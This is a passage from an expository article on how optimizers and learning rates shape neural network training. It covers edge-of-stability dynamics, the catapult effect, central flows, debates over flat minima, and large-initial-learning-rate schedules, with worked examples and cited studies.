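D(f, g) = √( average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all test inputs x )
```

The clearest case is a plain fully connected network trained with SGD and with Adam from the same starting weights. Its typical forecast error was about 0.627 with either optimizer, a difference of only 0.00002. But the two optimizers' predictions were 0.059 apart, while the predictions of two runs with the same optimizer and different starting weights were at most 0.018 apart.

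SGD and Adam are less clearly separated when their runs don't have matched starting points. Among the 13 independent runs, nine of twelve comparisons showed a larger distance between SGD and Adam runs than between runs of either optimizer alone, but only four of the nine still did after accounting for uncertainty. For one recurrent network, repeated SGD runs differed from each other more than they differed from the Adam runs.

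Networks with similar forecast errors can still lead to different decisions. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to sort stocks into portfolios by predicted volatility. The portfolios from two of the fully connected networks had nearly the same return per unit of risk before trading costs (0.420 and 0.411), but one replaced 16.3% of its holdings every day and the other 10.5%. The test period included data that the networks had trained on, so these figures illustrate the effect and do not estimate what a trader would earn.

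The experiment's training recipes also differed in more than the update rule. The convolutional network trained for 7 passes over the data with SGD but 50 with Adam and Muon, and Adam used the older form of weight decay. Some of the difference may therefore come from regularization or training length.

Volatility is so noisy that most of the forecast error is the same for every network. Two predictors that are 0.059 apart can lie on opposite sides of the best possible one, each about 0.03 away from it. This adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to each one's squared error of about 0.39, an increase of about 0.2%. So two networks can differ by almost a tenth of the typical error and both be nearly as accurate as the best possible predictor.

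On less noisy tasks, networks with the same test error have less room to differ. When two classifiers disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, so two networks with a test error of 7.65% can disagree on at most 15.3% of the test images. That is still up to 1,530 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and the limit does not apply to images unlike those in the test set. Predicting text is more like predicting volatility, because several next words are often plausible and even a perfect model would have a substantial loss. However, Cortesi and colleagues did not test text, and they point out that optimizers often differ in test performance too on images and language, so ties as close as theirs may be rarer on those tasks.

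## Flat and sharp minima: how the step size limits where training can settle

The learning rate, which researchers tuned for the best score in those comparisons, also limits where a run can end. If the loss curves too steeply around a solution, the optimizer overshoots at every step and cannot settle there, even if that solution fits the training data perfectly. For GD, a short calculation gives the limit.

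### The stability limit

Take a single weight x and the loss ½ a x², which is lowest at x = 0. The number a is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is a x, so one step of GD gives

```
x ← x − η a x = (1 − η a) x
```

Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature must be below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20:

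| Curvature | Factor per step | Distance after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 6.7 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 3,325 |

Where the curvature is above 20, every step lands on the other side of the minimum and further away than before.

With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. On a quadratic loss, GD moves along each of these directions independently, so it converges only if the learning rate is small enough for the sharpest one. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, GD converges with a learning rate of 0.09. With 0.11, it still converges along the flat direction but diverges along the sharp one.

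With β = 0.9, momentum raises the limit from 2/η to 3.8/η. Near the limit, the gradient changes sign at every step, so past gradients partly cancel in the running sum, which becomes g − 0.9g + 0.81g − … = g/1.9. Adam's limit is ten times higher, 38/η, because Adam averages past gradients instead of summing them.

### The catapult: an early jump to a flatter minimum

On a quadratic loss the curvature is the same everywhere, so GD diverges if its step size is above the limit. A neural network's loss has flatter and sharper regions, and GD can sometimes escape from a sharp region to a flat one.

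The model a × b × x, which multiplies its input by two weights in turn, is enough to show this. Let the only training example have input 1 and answer 1, so that the loss is ½(ab − 1)². It is zero wherever ab = 1, and the sharpness at such a point is a² + b². Suppose GD starts at (4, 0.3), near a minimum with a sharpness of 16. With a learning rate of 0.05 the limit is 40, and GD settles near (4, 0.25) within a few steps. With 0.15 the limit is 13.3, so GD cannot stay there:

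| Step | a | b | Error, ab − 1 | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 3.94 | −0.01 | −1.06 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 3.49 | −0.35 | −2.22 | 12.3 |
| 12 | 3.15 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 10.2 |
| end | 3.11 | 0.32 | 0 | 9.8 |

The error grows elevenfold in nine steps. The growing swings in b also shrink a, until the curvature falls below the limit and the error dies out.

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, named this the catapult effect and derived exact equations for it. For the two-weight model with an answer of 0 instead of 1, let f = ab be the output and λ = a² + b². One step of GD gives

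```
f ← (1 − ηλ + η² f²) f
λ ← λ + η f² (ηλ − 4)
```

If ηλ is below 2, a small f shrinks and λ hardly changes. If ηλ is between 2 and 4, f grows at first, while λ decreases according to the second equation, and it decreases faster when f is larger. Once ηλ falls below 2, f shrinks to zero. If ηλ is above 4, λ grows too and training diverges.

Lewkowycz and colleagues analysed wide networks of this form, then found the same three regimes in deep nonlinear networks trained with SGD on squared error. For ReLU networks, the upper limit on the learning rate was about 12/λ instead of 4/λ, where λ is the curvature at the start. The jump usually happens within about the first 100 steps. The equations above use the full training set, so the jump does not need random batches. Learning rates in the catapult range often gave the best test accuracy, though in the two-weight model both runs end at ab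 = 1 and so compute the same function.

### The edge of stability

The catapult happens when the starting weights are already too sharp for the learning rate. More often, training starts in a flat region and moves into sharper ones. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that GD on a neural network tends to raise the sharpness until it reaches 2/η, a rise they call progressive sharpening. The sharpness then stays at or slightly above 2/η.

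In one run, a small fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 200. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, as they would on a quadratic loss. After about 215 steps of growing swings, the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept going up and down over short stretches while falling over long ones.

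For many of the networks tested, gradient descent runs with different learning rates follow almost the same path through weight space until each reaches the sharpness limit set by its learning rate. Up to that point, the learning rate only determines how fast a run moves along the path. Afterwards it also affects where the run goes, because a higher rate forces the run off the shared path earlier, at a lower sharpness.

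A learning rate small enough to avoid the limit can be impractical. Cohen and colleagues followed GD's path with extremely small steps on VGG, a standard image network, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, GD would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas with a learning rate of 0.16 it fitted the training data in 329 steps. The limit at that rate is 12.5, less than a hundredth of the peak sharpness on the small-step path.

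Lowering the learning rate during a run raises the sharpness limit, so training can enter sharper regions that the earlier, higher rate kept it out of. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit of 300.

The pattern has exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, because the loss flattens out as the signed scores grow. Sharpness rises less in very wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. With SGD, it does not settle at a predictable value, though higher learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. Nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises. In simple models such as a × b × x, GD often ends with sharpness well below the limit, as in the example above, where the sharpness was 9.8 and the limit was 13.3. Zhu,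 Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function on which GD ends with sharpness just below 2/η, and proved why it does so in a large region around the minimum.

### What the oscillations do on average

At the edge of stability, the oscillations keep GD from diverging because they lower the sharpness. Consider the loss ½ y x², a valley whose floor runs along x = 0 and whose curvature across the floor is y. The slope along y is ½ x², which is zero on the floor and 0.005 at both x = 0.1 and x = −0.1. As GD oscillates across the valley, it therefore reduces y on both sides and drifts toward the part where the valley is wider.

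Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into a general description of training. They average the position of the weights over the rapid oscillations and ask what smooth path remains. If the weights are displaced from this average by a distance x along the sharpest direction u, the gradient there is approximately

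```
∇L + x S u + ½ x² ∇S
```

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the average position, S is the sharpness and ∇S is the direction in which S rises fastest. The middle term changes sign with x and averages out. The last term contains x², which is never negative, so it remains. The smooth path, called the central flow, then follows

```
dw/dt = −η [ ∇L + ½ σ² ∇S ]
```

where σ² is the average of x². The second term acts as a penalty on sharpness, although nobody wrote one into the loss.

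Cohen and colleagues find σ² from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value of σ² exactly cancels the rise in sharpness that the loss gradient would otherwise cause. The averaged path of GD is therefore ordinary descent on the loss, minus the part of each step that would push the sharpness above 2/η. When the sharpness is below 2/η, there are no oscillations and the penalty is zero.

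This derivation is informal, but its predictions closely match real training runs. Cohen and colleagues tested it on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and recurrent networks, and it predicted both the long-term path of the weights and the size of the oscillations. The predictions are less accurate at high learning rates and with cross-entropy loss. The experiments used small networks because the calculation takes a lot of compute, and every training step used the full dataset.

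Oscillation across the valley partly explains why the loss can fall quickly when the learning rate decays. The oscillating weights are on the valley walls, where the loss is higher than at their average position on the floor. A lower learning rate shrinks the oscillations, so the loss can fall without much movement along the valley.

### Adam can move into sharper regions

For Adam, the step size limits the preconditioned sharpness, which is the curvature after dividing by Adam's denominators. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that this sharpness rises to 38/η and stays there when β₁ = 0.9 and each step uses the full dataset. For seven other adaptive methods, it settled near the limit predicted for each.

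This limit constrains the ordinary sharpness much less than GD's limit does. With a learning rate of 0.001, Adam's limit on the preconditioned sharpness is 38,000. The ordinary sharpness can then reach 38 if every denominator is 0.001, or 380 if every denominator is 0.01. The denominators also change during training. When Adam becomes unstable, the oscillations produce large gradients, which enlarge the denominators and shrink the steps. This can restore stability without a move to a flatter region. In a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the ordinary sharpness kept rising long after the preconditioned sharpness had levelled off. When Cohen and colleagues froze the denominators at values from partway through a run and trained the network again, the ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising at the limit, as it does under GD.

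With a small learning rate, Adam restored stability mainly by enlarging its denominators, while with a larger one it often jumped to a flatter region, much like the catapult. Image networks trained to the same training loss ended in sharper minima when the learning rate or β₂ was small. Among runs that took a similar number of steps, Adam's solutions were generally much sharper than those of GD with momentum, but momentum at a small learning rate can reach a sharper solution than Adam at a large one.

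Warm-up also affects the curvature. In a transformer for translation, the learning rate η rose for 40,000 steps, which steadily lowered the limit of 38/η on the preconditioned sharpness. The sharpness first climbed to the limit or just short of it, then fell with it for the rest of the warm-up.

The central-flow paper explains how this differs from GD, using RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. In a simplified version with one denominator for all weights, the oscillations adjust the denominator until the actual step size averages 2/S, the largest that is stable at the current sharpness. The averaged path is

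```
dw/dt = −(2/S) [ ∇L + ½ σ² ∇S ]
```

The learning rate η no longer appears in the step size and affects the path only through σ², so a higher η penalizes sharpness more. In full RMSProp at high learning rates, doubling η makes the oscillations larger and quadruples the squared-gradient averages, which leaves the steps η/√v unchanged. A higher learning rate still speeds up training in the long run, because the stronger penalty leads training into flatter regions where larger steps are stable. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from the equations, the simulated run entered sharper regions and trained more slowly.

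At the edge of stability, the learning rate sets an upper limit on sharpness for gradient descent. For these adaptive methods, it determines how strongly training avoids sharpness but sets no fixed limit on ordinary sharpness.

### How accurate the predicted limits are

The predicted limits assume that the optimizer oscillates along the single sharpest direction. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, tested these limits by training a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with thirteen optimizers at five learning rates each, using the full dataset at every step. They divided the sharpness at which each run settled by the predicted limit, after adjusting for momentum and denominators. The ratio ranged from 0.79 to 21.07.

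AdaGrad, which divides each weight's step by the root of the sum of all its past squared gradients, had the largest ratio, 21.07 at a learning rate of 0.1, up from 1.42 at 0.01. Even plain GD's ratio rose from 0.90 at the lowest learning rate to 1.62 at the highest. Adam, AdamW and GD with momentum stayed close to the prediction.

Lee and Lee propose measuring the curvature along the step that the optimizer actually takes:

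```
ζ = 1 − (actual decrease in loss) / (decrease that the slope alone predicts)
```

ζ is 0 when the loss falls by as much as its slope predicts, 1 when curvature cancels the whole decrease, and above 1 when the loss rises. On the one-weight quadratic, ζ equals ηa/2, so it reaches 1 when the curvature a reaches the earlier limit of 2/η.

| Optimizer | Sharpness ÷ predicted limit | Corrected measure ζ |
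|---|---|---|
| GD | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| GD with momentum | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Adam | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AdamW | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| AdaGrad, learning rate 0.1 | 21.07 | 1.00 |

The corrected measure is also faster to compute than the sharpness, taking about 5 milliseconds per step instead of 110 for a network with 777,000 weights. However, a value near 1 means only that curvature cancels most of the decrease expected from the slope. It does not determine how sharp the solution is, and GD at the highest learning rate still ended with a sharpness about 60% above the 2/η limit. The experiments cover one small network trained without random batches, so the size of the deviations may differ in other settings.

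Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, found similarly that Adam's preconditioned curvature along the gradient stays near the limit even when the preconditioned sharpness is far above it, which happens mostly when momentum is low. The reason is easiest to see for a weight whose gradient is zero. Adam's denominator for that weight shrinks toward epsilon, so the weight's preconditioned curvature becomes very large, but it has no effect on training because Adam never moves the weight.

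Their analysis also explains why Adam can reach its edge on a loss whose curvature never changes. As Adam approaches the minimum, the gradients shrink, the denominators shrink with them, and the steps become too large. Adam then overshoots, the gradients and denominators grow, and the cycle repeats. Fong and Yang proved versions of this feedback for quadratic losses. In networks up to GPT-2 medium, they also observed the sign of this feedback, which is that successive gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Averaging the weights over time smoothed the loss and often lowered it.

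Two other papers extend the smooth description to Adam. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) tracks the midpoint between successive weight settings and the distance between them, as if the two settings were the ends of a rod. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW, and shows that the central flow for GD averages the rod's motion over a longer time. In Regis and Chewi's experiments, both descriptions continue to match the real runs at the edge of stability, where a model without oscillations becomes inaccurate.

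### Do flat minima generalize better?

The limit on sharpness would matter for test accuracy if flat minima generalized better, an idea that goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. They described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays about the same. Weights in such a region can be specified less precisely, which shortens the model's description, and they argued that a model with a short description should overfit less.

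A more geometric version of the idea treats the loss on new data as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the shift moves the minimum by 0.1, the loss at the old minimum rises by about 0.01 where the curvature is 2, but by 0.5 where it is 100. Keskar and colleagues supported the idea experimentally in 2017, finding that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy than training with small ones. But Hoffer and colleagues reported the same year that longer training and an adjusted learning rate could close this accuracy gap, so batch size alone did not determine the result.

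Sharpness-aware minimization, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, modifies the optimizer to favour flat minima. At each step it first moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. The method therefore lowers the loss in a neighbourhood of the weights instead of at a single point, but it requires two gradient computations per step. Foret and colleagues reported better accuracy on several image benchmarks. Lower sharpness may not be the reason for the improvement, because the method changes the whole training path.

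Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a basic objection: the same function can have very different sharpness depending on how the weights represent it. In the model a × b × x, every pair with ab = 1 returns its input unchanged:

| Weights (a, b) | Output for input x | Sharpness | Highest stable learning rate for GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | 1 |
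| (10, 0.1) | x | 100 | 0.02 |
| (100, 0.01) | x | 10,000 | 0.0002 |

All three have the same error on any test set, so their sharpness cannot explain how well they generalize. The same holds for ReLU networks, because multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, this rescaling can make the sharpness of any minimum with nonzero curvature arbitrarily large. They also show that measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region does not help, because that volume is infinite for every minimum.

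One reply is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling does not affect, for example by changing each weight by the same percentage. Raising both weights by 1% changes the product ab from 1 to 1.0201 for all three pairs, so all three are equally flat. This removes the objection in principle, but *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that such measures still predict generalization poorly in modern settings. Sharpness and generalization were clearly correlated in some restricted comparisons, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one combination of data augmentation methods. The correlation disappeared when all models were compared together, and among vision transformers it was much lower even within groups that shared an augmentation. The correlation also depended on the data and on whether training started from random or pretrained weights.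 The paper therefore advises against general statements such as "flatter minima generalize better".

In the 2022 study of Adam, higher learning rates and higher β₂ gave both flatter solutions and better test accuracy. This shows how flatness and accuracy can become correlated within one family of models, but the better accuracy may come from some other effect of these settings.

The stability limit does not depend on this dispute. GD with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), although both networks compute the same function. Here the learning rate restricts only which weights GD can settle on. It also rules out a function when even the flattest weights for that function are too sharp. If the answer in the example is c instead of 1, the flattest solution has a = b and a sharpness of 2c, so GD with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle on a perfect fit only if c is at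 most 10.

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry proved a related result in 2021 for networks with one input and one hidden layer. The minima where training can remain stable represent functions with limited total bending, and a higher learning rate tightens that limit. For larger networks, it is much less clear how often the stability requirement rules out a function entirely and how often it rules out only some of the weight settings that produce it. Cohen and colleagues, who documented the edge of stability, wrote that they did not know whether sharp solutions differ from flat ones in any important way.

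## A large learning rate at the start: what a schedule changes

Lowering the learning rate lets training enter sharper regions, but a high rate at the start still affects the result. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data, once with an initial rate of 0.1 and once with 0.01. Both schedules divided the rate by five after 60, 120 and 150 passes. For the first 60 passes, the run that started at 0.01 was more accurate on both training and held-out images. After the first cut, the run that started at 0.1 overtook it and finished with 90.4% accuracy on held-out images, against 84.9%.

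After 50 passes, the run that ended up better was still behind. Li and colleagues explain the reversal by the order in which a network learns patterns. The learning rate affects which patterns it learns first, and once it can classify an example with those patterns, it learns little more from that example.

### Two patterns, two orders

To prove that this can happen, they constructed inputs with two halves, either of which is enough to predict the label.

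The first half is a noisy point in many dimensions, and its position along one fixed direction determines the label. This pattern is easy to fit because a linear classifier can fit it, but hard to generalize because it takes many examples to tell the right direction from the noise in all the others.

The second half points in one of three directions that lie close together, z − ζ, z and z + ζ. The middle direction is labeled plus and the outer two are labeled minus. This pattern is easy to generalize because a few examples are enough to show the whole rule. It is hard to fit, though a neural network can memorize it. No linear classifier can represent it, because a linear score at the middle point is the average of the scores at the outer two.

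Suppose 20% of the examples contain only the first half, 20% contain only the second, and 60% contain both. With a small learning rate, the network quickly memorizes the three directions in the second half. It then classifies the 60% confidently, so they almost stop affecting the weights, as examples far from the boundary do in logistic regression. The network therefore learns the pattern in the first half almost entirely from the 20% of examples that contain only that half. Those are too few examples for so many dimensions, so the network fits their noise.

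With a large rate, the order reverses. The analysis adds random noise to every gradient as a stand-in for the randomness of small batches, and a larger rate lets more of this noise into the weights. To score the middle direction above both its neighbours, the network's function has to bend between them, and a ReLU network bends only where a hidden unit switches on or off. The noise keeps moving these switching points, so the bend cannot form. If g is the part of the output that depends on the second half, the bend is

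```
g(z + ζ) + g(z − ζ) − 2 g(z)
```

and Li and colleagues prove that it stays close to zero for as long as the rate is high. The first pattern needs no such precision, so the network learns it from all 80% of the examples that contain it. The loss then stalls at about 0.14, because the network is still guessing on the remaining 20%, at a cost of log 2 ≈ 0.69 each.

When the rate drops, the noise shrinks and the network learns the three directions from that last 20%, which is enough data for such a simple rule. It also keeps what it learned before. Li and colleagues prove that after the drop, the share of hidden units that switch on or off for a given input is at most on the order of √(η₂/η₁), where η₁ is the large rate and η₂ the small one, or about a tenth for a hundredfold cut. The network already fits the examples with the first pattern, so they hardly change the weights that detect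 it.

In the theorem, the test error of the network trained with a small learning rate is at least proportional to p, the share of examples that contain only the first pattern. For the network that starts with a large rate, the bound is about √(d/N) times as large, where d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of examples. The proof covers a very wide network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, and it assumes simpler noise than real batches produce.

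### A patch that small steps memorize

Li and colleagues then created a similar situation with real images. They put a 7-by-7-pixel patch, whose slight variations reveal the class, in the middle of CIFAR-10 images. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% consisted of the patch alone, and 64% contained both. Over 60 passes through the training data, the large learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 after 30 passes, while the small rate stayed at 0.004.

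| Training | Accuracy on images without the patch | Accuracy on a mixed set like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Large rate, then small | 87.6% | 95.4% |
| Small rate throughout | 69.9% | 92.8% |
| Small rate with added noise, then without | 81.4% | 94.4% |

On the mixed set, the first two networks differ by less than 3 points, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal that one of them depends on the patch. On clean images they differ by almost 18 points. Part of that gap is unrelated to the patch, since the large rate also gave higher accuracy on unmodified data, 90% against 83%. But training with the patch lowered accuracy on clean images by only 2 points with the large rate, compared with about 13 with the small rate. A network trained with the small rate on just 10,000 clean images reached 65%, so the 69.9% reached by the small-rate network trained with the patch suggests that it learned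 little about the objects from the images that also had a patch.

The third row tests the explanation. The learning rate stayed at 0.004, but Li and colleagues added random noise to the input of every ReLU and reduced it almost to zero after pass 30. On unmodified CIFAR-10, the same method raised the small rate's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7% in a single run, close to the large rate's 90.4%. If noise can replace most of the effect, the benefit of large steps in these experiments comes mainly from limiting the network's precision rather than from moving the weights farther. In the patch experiment, Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the patch so that the networks would neither all ignore it nor all memorize it. The experiment therefore does not show how often ordinary data contain such patterns.

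### Large steps, then small steps

Leclerc and Madry (2020), in *The Two Regimes of Deep Network Training*, studied the same schedules in terms of optimization. They defined a large-step regime, which uses the highest learning rate that does not make training diverge, and a small-step regime, which uses the highest rate at which the loss falls consistently. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, these rates were 0.1 and 0.001. In the small-step regime, the training loss fell faster and further, but the network generalized worse.

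With small steps, momentum speeds up training considerably, as it does on convex problems. With large steps, Leclerc and Madry found that the momentum vector was almost perpendicular to the direction of the eventual solution, and they could reproduce momentum's effect just by raising the learning rate. When they plotted test accuracy against the learning rate for three momentum values, the curves were nearly identical apart from a sideways shift. The size of the actual step determined the accuracy, whether it came from the learning rate or from momentum.

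Leclerc and Madry then tried a two-phase schedule, with SGD at a high learning rate and no momentum, followed by SGD at a low rate and more momentum than usual. With at least one switching time, it matched or beat the standard three-step schedule on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet they chose the settings by hand and tried only a few switching times. They suggest informally that large steps move the network between valleys of the loss, while small steps descend within one.

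### How large is large enough

In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) found that only a narrow range of large learning rates works well. Their main experiments use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, modified so that multiplying its weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. In such a network, growing weights make each step relatively smaller, which acts like a decay of the learning rate, so they kept the length of the weight vector fixed. They trained each network for 200 passes over the training data at one constant rate, then either trained it for another 200 passes at a low rate or averaged the weights from several successive passes.

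The outcome depends on where the first rate lies relative to the convergence threshold, the rate above which training at a constant rate no longer fits the training set:

| Initial rate | During the first phase | After switching to a low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | fits the data | accuracy hardly changes |
| Slightly above | loss levels off above zero | best accuracy, whichever low rate follows |
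| Far above | loss levels off higher | worse accuracy, which depends on the low rate |
| Extreme | no better than guessing | close to a fresh start |

When the first learning rate was slightly above the threshold, the networks produced by different low rates were close together, and training error stayed low along the straight line between them in weight space. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the first phase had found a basin containing only good solutions. When the first rate was much higher, different low rates led to separate solutions with an error barrier between them.

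They also examined which features the networks used in an artificial task, where each input had 16 features and any one of them was enough to determine the class. Networks with low initial rates relied on all 16 about equally and learned none of them reliably. Near the best initial rates, a network relied much more on a few features, and it kept this preference through the second phase at a low rate. At still higher rates, the networks could no longer extract useful features.

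Sadrtdinov and colleagues filtered the CIFAR-10 test images so that only coarse, medium or fine detail remained. Networks trained with the best initial learning rates recognized objects mainly by medium detail, while those trained with low rates relied somewhat more on background colour and coarse shapes. This result fits poorly with the idea that large steps simply favour whatever is easiest to fit. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that large steps can favour a more complex feature if it predicts the label better.

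The accuracy results also held for a ResNet-18 with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, and for a vision transformer trained with Adam, though the advantage was slightly less clear there. A small convolutional network benefited less and showed no clear specialization. The experiments cover only images and artificial data. Sadrtdinov and colleagues warn that relying on few features could hurt if those features are spurious.

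These results also bear on the dispute about flat minima. At the same training loss, two groups of networks trained with different initial learning rates had similar test errors, but their sharpness, measured here by the average size of the gradient on a batch, differed almost twofold.

### Shortcuts and confident mistakes

A spurious feature is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested how the learning rate affects a network's reliance on such features. In one dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its class in 97.5% of the training images but is unrelated to class in the test images. Another places a second, brighter digit next to the one to be recognized, and a third combines photographs of objects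 with digits. In most experiments, they trained the network with SGD at a constant learning rate, without weight decay, until it classified every training example correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates they tried.

| Task | Network | Misleading feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | colour | 68.3% | 91.5% |
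| Coloured digits | fully connected | colour | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Two digits | ResNet-50 | brighter digit | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photograph and digit | ResNet-18 | digit | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Photograph and digit | fully connected | digit | 35.2% | 35.4% |

Higher rates generally gave higher test accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable. All these networks fit their training data perfectly, so the learning rate changed the function they computed. The effect was large for the deep image networks and small or absent for the fully connected ones.

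The results were similar with Adam, with PSGD (an optimizer that rescales gradients using estimates of curvature), and with schedules that lower the rate. With AdamW and a pretrained Swin transformer on celebrity photographs, where hair colour is the misleading feature, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect through confident mistakes. Networks usually pick up the simple spurious feature first, whatever the rate, so early in training they get the typical examples right and the exceptions wrong. A large rate makes the weights grow quickly, which raises the network's scores. The loss on a correct answer then shrinks exponentially, but the loss on a wrong one grows in proportion to the score. For two classes, suppose that 97.5% of the examples have a signed score of s and the 2.5% that are exceptions have −s:

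| s | Exceptions' share of the loss | Exceptions' share of the total pull on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 2 | 30% | 16% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

At high scores, a few exceptions dominate the updates and push the network away from the spurious feature. With a small learning rate, the network has time to memorize the exceptions one by one while it keeps using the colour. Across learning rates, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from exceptions at any point in training. This correlation supports the account, but Barsbey and colleagues say a full explanation is still far off.

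This mechanism differs from the one in the patch experiment, where networks could not fit the patch's pattern with large steps. Here, networks learn colour first at any learning rate and unlearn it only because some training digits have the wrong colour. If every training digit had the expected colour, a network relying on colour would make no mistakes to learn from, and this mechanism could not work.

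Networks trained with larger learning rates were also easier to compress. Barsbey and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the units from the ResNet-18 trained on coloured digits. On average, the network kept 25% of its accuracy at the worst learning rate and 77% at the best. Varying the batch size, momentum or strength of sharpness-aware minimization could match the gain in accuracy on the same task, raising it from about 68% to 90–91%, but none of the three made the network quite as compressible as the best learning rate did.

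Ordinary image datasets may also contain hidden spurious features. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on image backgrounds and generalized better.

### Which effects need the drop

A large learning rate is enough to produce the resistance to spurious features, since most of the networks in these experiments never lowered it. The rate also does not have to stay high for long. Barsbey and colleagues started a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 0.1 and then lowered the rate to 0.001. If the high rate lasted for about 1,000 steps, or two passes over the data at 100 images per batch, the final accuracy was almost as good as with 0.1 throughout. The preference for a few features in the artificial task also appears during the high-rate phase and persists afterwards.

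The reversal in the first experiment does depend on the order of the high and low rates. The network cannot learn the pattern that requires precision while the rate is high, and it learns that pattern too early if the rate is low from the beginning. Noise has to decrease after the first phase, but lowering the rate is only one way to reduce it. Li and colleagues removed the noise they had added without changing the rate, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues got good solutions by averaging weights while the rate stayed high.

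Dropping the learning rate too abruptly can also reduce accuracy. When the first rate was far above the convergence threshold, going straight to a low rate gave a worse network, but 200 extra passes at a rate just above the threshold recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. This favours schedules that decay gradually, because they pass through the useful range even if they start too high.

Raising the learning rate later can partly make up for starting with a low one. In Sadrtdinov and colleagues' experiments, a much higher rate in the second phase moved the network out of its first minimum and into a better one, similar to the catapult effect. The result was no better than training at that higher rate from the beginning, and it was worse than the best two-phase runs.

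Training longer at a constant rate can only partly replace the schedule. Near the threshold, networks trained at a constant rate until they fit the data reached about the same accuracy as networks trained in two phases. But the number of passes the constant-rate networks needed rose so steeply that Sadrtdinov and colleagues think the best accuracy cannot be reached this way in a realistic time.

### Language models

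For large language models, cosine decay used to be the standard schedule, but it requires choosing the length of training in advance. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that mainstream projects have recently adopted warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate constant after warm-up, often for weeks or months, and lowers it only at the end. As in the image experiments, the loss stays fairly high while the rate is constant and drops sharply when the rate falls.

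The choice between cosine decay and warmup-stable-decay may matter little for the loss. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes the training of a small language model, reports a final training loss of 3.125 both for cosine decay and for warmup-stable-decay with the decay over the last 20% of training. With the decay over the last 10%, the loss was 3.234, and with 30% it was 3.172. The comparison is coarse. A run with no final decay ended at 3.188, better than the run with 10%, which suggests that chance differences between runs are about as large as the effects of the schedule. The reported losses are also all rounded multiples of 1/64, as one would expect from low-precision arithmetic, so the two losses reported as 3.125 could have differed by up to about 0.016.

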